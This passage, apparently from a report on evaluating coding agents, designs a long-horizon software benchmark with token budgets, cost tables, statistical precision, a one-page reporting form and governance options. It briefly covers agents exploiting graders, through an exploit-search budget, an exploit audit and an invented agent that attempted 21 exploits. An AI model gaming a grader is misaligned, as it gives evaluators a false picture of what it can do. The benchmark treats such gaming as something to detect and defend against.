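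All the figures in this design are assumptions unless the text names a source. It has 60 tasks, and the agent attempts each one five times, for 300 runs:

| Band | Typical human time | Tasks | Token limit per run | Average use | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 hours | 20 | 20 million | 8 million | $8 |
| Medium | 20 hours | 20 | 100 million | 40 million | $40 |
| Long | 100 hours | 20 | 500 million | 200 million | $200 |

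The limit is 5 million tokens for each hour the task would take a human, counting reused history. That should be generous. One of AISI's cyber tests takes an expert about 20 hours, so the limit would be about 100 million tokens, and no model completed that test with a budget below 30 million. The agent is told its limit, as an employee would be.

The price of about $1 per million tokens is based on Claude Opus 4.8's June 2026 prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Output made up about 0.5% of all tokens in SWE-Marathon. If 90% of the tokens are reused history at a tenth of the input price, a million tokens cost 0.9 × $0.50 + 0.095 × $5 + 0.005 × $25, or $1.05. The assumed $200 for a long run is close to the $251 that Epoch AI paid for the gotree rebuild.

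With a 40% pass rate and a within-task correlation of 0.7, running each task five times instead of once reduces the standard error only from 6.3 to 5.5 points. The extra runs help much more when a buyer compares two agents on the same tasks. If the agents' success rates across tasks have a 0.8 correlation, the standard error of the gap between them falls from 5.9 to 4.0 points, which lowers the smallest convincing gap from 12 points to 8.

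To draw a budget curve, the harness saves a copy of the code at 5%, 20% and 50% of the token limit, and the hidden grader scores each copy after the run. Because an agent may pace itself to its limit, the tester also makes 15 separate runs with a fifth of the usual limit. If the score is still rising at the full limit, the tester should report the final score as a lower bound.

Twelve of the medium tasks also have checkpoints for four stages, so a developer can estimate the horizon residual. Peng and colleagues' rules for such comparisons apply. The designer publishes the stages, and what each checkpoint reveals, before anyone runs the test. Each stage gets a quarter of the task's token limit, so the separate runs together get as many tokens as the full run. A second engineer divides the same tasks differently, and the tester draws a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign under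 both divisions. Even so, 60 full runs can detect only large effects. If an agent were expected to complete 41% of them, the shortfall would be clear only if it completed fewer than about 25%.

Finally, two maintainers review ten passing submissions from each band, without knowing which agent wrote them. Suppose an agent passes 60%, 40% and 20% of its runs in the three bands, and the maintainers accept seven, five and three of the ten submissions. The estimated shares of acceptable work are then 42%, 20% and 6%, or 23% overall. The small number of reviews alone makes that figure uncertain by about 7 points either way. Because maintainers also reject some human work, they review 15 reference solutions mixed in with the agents' submissions.

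### What it would cost

At $100 an hour for everyone involved, setting up the benchmark costs about $1.26 million:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, graders and reference solutions | 50, 120 or 300 hours per task, including rejected drafts | $940,000 |
| Pilot runs | Three runs on each of 90 candidates | $22,000 |
| Searching for exploits and fixing them | 10 hours per task | $60,000 |
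| Checkpoints | 20 hours on each of 12 tasks | $24,000 |
| Timed people | Three successful times on 10 short, 5 medium and 2 long tasks; 51% of attempts succeed, as in METR's data | $200,000 |
| Review of reference solutions | 120 hours | $12,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,258,000** |

Testing one agent then costs about $70,000:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs | 300 | $24,800 |
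| Small-budget runs | 15 | $600 |
| Machines | 2,000 hours at $1 | $2,000 |
| Runs from checkpoints | 480 at $10 | $4,800 |
| Exploit audit | $5 per run for a model, plus an hour's reading for each of 40 flagged runs | $5,500 |
| Maintainer review | 30 submissions, two reviewers, 1, 3 or 8 hours each | $24,000 |
| Staff | Two weeks | $8,000 |
| **Total** | | **$69,700** |

The least certain assumption is the time needed to write a long task. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on tasks much smaller than these. If a long task takes 600 hours instead of 300, the setup cost rises by $600,000. Token prices matter less. If they fell by 90%, testing an agent would still cost more than $40,000, mostly for people's time.

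If the operator tests 20 agents, each agent's share of the setup cost is about $63,000, which brings the total to about $133,000 per agent. A leading AI company launching a model can afford that, but a developer who wants to check every small change cannot. Desai and colleagues likewise recommend SWE-Marathon for infrequent tests of leading agents, not for use during development.

### A one-page reporting form

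Scores on the same benchmark are often impossible to compare because the published results don't explain how the tester got them. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the headline score. The paper also regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the reporting rule moved scores by up to 20.9 points. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another.

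Papers that introduce benchmarks also leave out a lot. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described the benchmark version, harness, model settings, costs and failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and none gave the cost of running the models. One person did the scoring, so the averages are rough, but the missing costs are easy to confirm.

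A one-page form could cover most of this. The last column describes an invented agent:

| Field | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and tasks | Decision, population, task version | Choosing an agent for business web software; version 1.0; 20 public and 40 private tasks |
| Agent | Model, harness, settings, dates | Agent Z 3.1 in its developer's harness 2.4; sub-agents on; 3–14 November |
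| Environment | Exact container image, memory, network access | Image fingerprints attached; 32 GB; package downloads only |
| Budget | Limit, method of counting, scores at smaller budgets | 20, 100 or 500 million tokens including reused history; 9% of runs reached the limit; 24% pass rate at a fifth of the limit |
| Runs | Started, crashed, repeated, excluded | 312 started; 12 crashed before the first step and were repeated; none excluded |
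| Grader | Version, known errors, human review | Version 1.0; maintainers accepted 15 of 30 passing submissions |
| Interventions | Help from people during runs | None |
| Exploits | Attempted, submitted, effect on score | 21 attempted; 12 submitted, all scored zero |
| Result | Pass rate by band and overall | 60%, 40% and 20%; 40% overall; estimated 23% acceptable to maintainers |
| Cost | Total, price date, cost per success | $24,800 for the model at November prices; $207 per pass; $365 per acceptable result |
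| Uncertainty | Range for similar tasks, smallest convincing gap | 29–51%; 8 points |
| Records | Available logs, reasons for withholding others | Public-task logs online; private-task logs open to an auditor |

Some fields need more precision than testers usually give. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for a container's fingerprint because the container's name can later point to different software. Token counts also need a definition, since Masters and colleagues found two accounting systems, one of which gave twice the total of the other for the same request. The field for interventions matters most when people work alongside the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends that testers report how often people stepped in and how severe the failures were, along with repeated trials and costs.

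The form is only a summary. With the full logs, another researcher could apply a different scoring rule without paying for 300 new runs. Masters and colleagues propose publishing those logs along with each scoring rule and a list of what that rule leaves out. For private tasks, a complete log would reveal the task, so the tester has to withhold part of it and say so.

### Conflicts that remain

Splitting the tasks into 20 public and 40 private ones, much as MirrorCode does, is only a compromise between openness and secrecy. With so few tasks, the public score could plausibly exceed the private one by up to about 23 points by chance, so a modest advantage from training on the public tasks would go unnoticed.

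This design also leaves the specification dilemma unresolved. If a job starts with the complaint that customers find the invoices confusing, the designer has to add a specific requirement or pay people to judge every result. Maintainers see only a tenth of the runs, all of which have already passed the tests.

Including long tasks leaves money for fewer tasks overall. The long band accounts for about 80% of the cost of the full runs and 64% of the time spent writing tasks. For the price of writing one long task, the designer could write six short ones and get a more precise average. But that average would apply to four-hour jobs, and a buyer interested in 100-hour jobs would have to extrapolate.

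Fresh tasks also make it harder to track progress, because testers can't always rerun older models on them. METR's update covered only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier results, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A designer could replace a third of the tasks each year and run two older agents on the new ones to measure any change in difficulty. At least one of those agents should use an open-weight model and an archived harness, which nobody can withdraw. The new tasks would cost about $340,000 a year and the extra runs about $17,000.

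### Who runs it, pays for it and retires tasks

An AI company shouldn't run the benchmark, because it could see the private tasks and would have an interest in the result. A public body could run it instead. NIST's *FAQs* describe the AITE programme, in which NIST tests volunteers' models on hidden data and publishes the scores. Its first tasks, planned for summer 2026, concern quantum dots, genomics and video. The same arrangement could suit coding agents, although they need far longer runs and a machine on which to build software. A university or non-profit could also run the benchmark, if it had stable funding and no investment in the companies it tests.

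Funding is difficult because everyone benefits from a good benchmark whether or not they paid for it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation infrastructure a public good that no organisation has enough incentive to build alone. Developers could reasonably pay the $70,000 for testing their own agents, if they pay in advance and the operator publishes every result. Otherwise a developer could pay for several tests and publish only the best result. Governments, foundations or a group of large buyers would have to fund the tasks, since an operator that depends on developers for its whole budget may hesitate to adopt tasks that make them look bad. The operator could waive the fee for small developers of open-weight models.

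Before the first results arrive, the operator also needs to set rules for retiring tasks. If two independent engineers agree that a grader rejects correct work, the operator should remove or repair the task and recalculate every agent's score. If a private task leaks, the operator should move it to the public set. A task that every agent passes should stay because the buyer cares about easy jobs too, but one run is enough to check that agents still pass it. Old results should remain visible after a correction, as they do in Batzner and colleagues' shared database, where nobody can edit an accepted record and corrections appear as separate entries.

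The same applies to the stages. Peng and colleagues describe dividing a task into stages as a governance problem, because whoever chooses the stages affects every number calculated from them. They recommend that experts write or review the stages and that the benchmark keep a version history.

### One standard or common reporting rules

A single standard would make scores easy to understand. A buyer could compare two products without learning how a dozen benchmarks work, and a company couldn't choose the ones where its model leads. Paying $1.26 million once would also be cheaper than having ten groups pay for ten smaller benchmarks, each with too few tasks to distinguish similar agents. SWE-bench Verified offered much of this for a while, despite its faults.

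But a standard benchmark gives companies a reason to train their models on similar tasks, and that reason grows as their sales depend more on the score. One benchmark also can't represent everyone's work. Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra on Multi-step SWE and lost to it on ExpertCrowd-SWE, and averaging their scores on the two benchmarks would mislead a buyer whose work resembles only one of them. NIST's guidance has moved towards customised tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". However, few companies could afford a test like the one costed above, so most would have to use somebody else's or test on only a handful of tasks.

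The alternative is to keep many benchmarks and agree on how to report them. *Every Eval Ever* supplies a common file format, and by May 2026 its database covered 2,273 benchmarks whose results had come in 31 formats. It accepts incomplete records, which makes it easy to join but lets testers leave out the harness or the cost. Official guidance on agents is also incomplete. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agentic evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, harnesses and sandboxes.

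Reporting rules don't make scores from different benchmarks comparable either. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* adds that averaging scores across many benchmarks won't cancel out the effects of their harnesses, because those effects may not average to zero.

Common reporting rules are still the better place to start. They take little effort, they work with existing benchmarks, and a faulty test does less damage when buyers can check it against others. Journals, leaderboards and large customers could make the rules compulsory by refusing to consider scores that don't follow them. The benchmarks could also share a small set of tasks, with the same budget and grader, that every tester runs alongside their own. Twenty shared tasks would be too few to rank similar agents, but they would show when two testers got very different results from supposedly the same agent.
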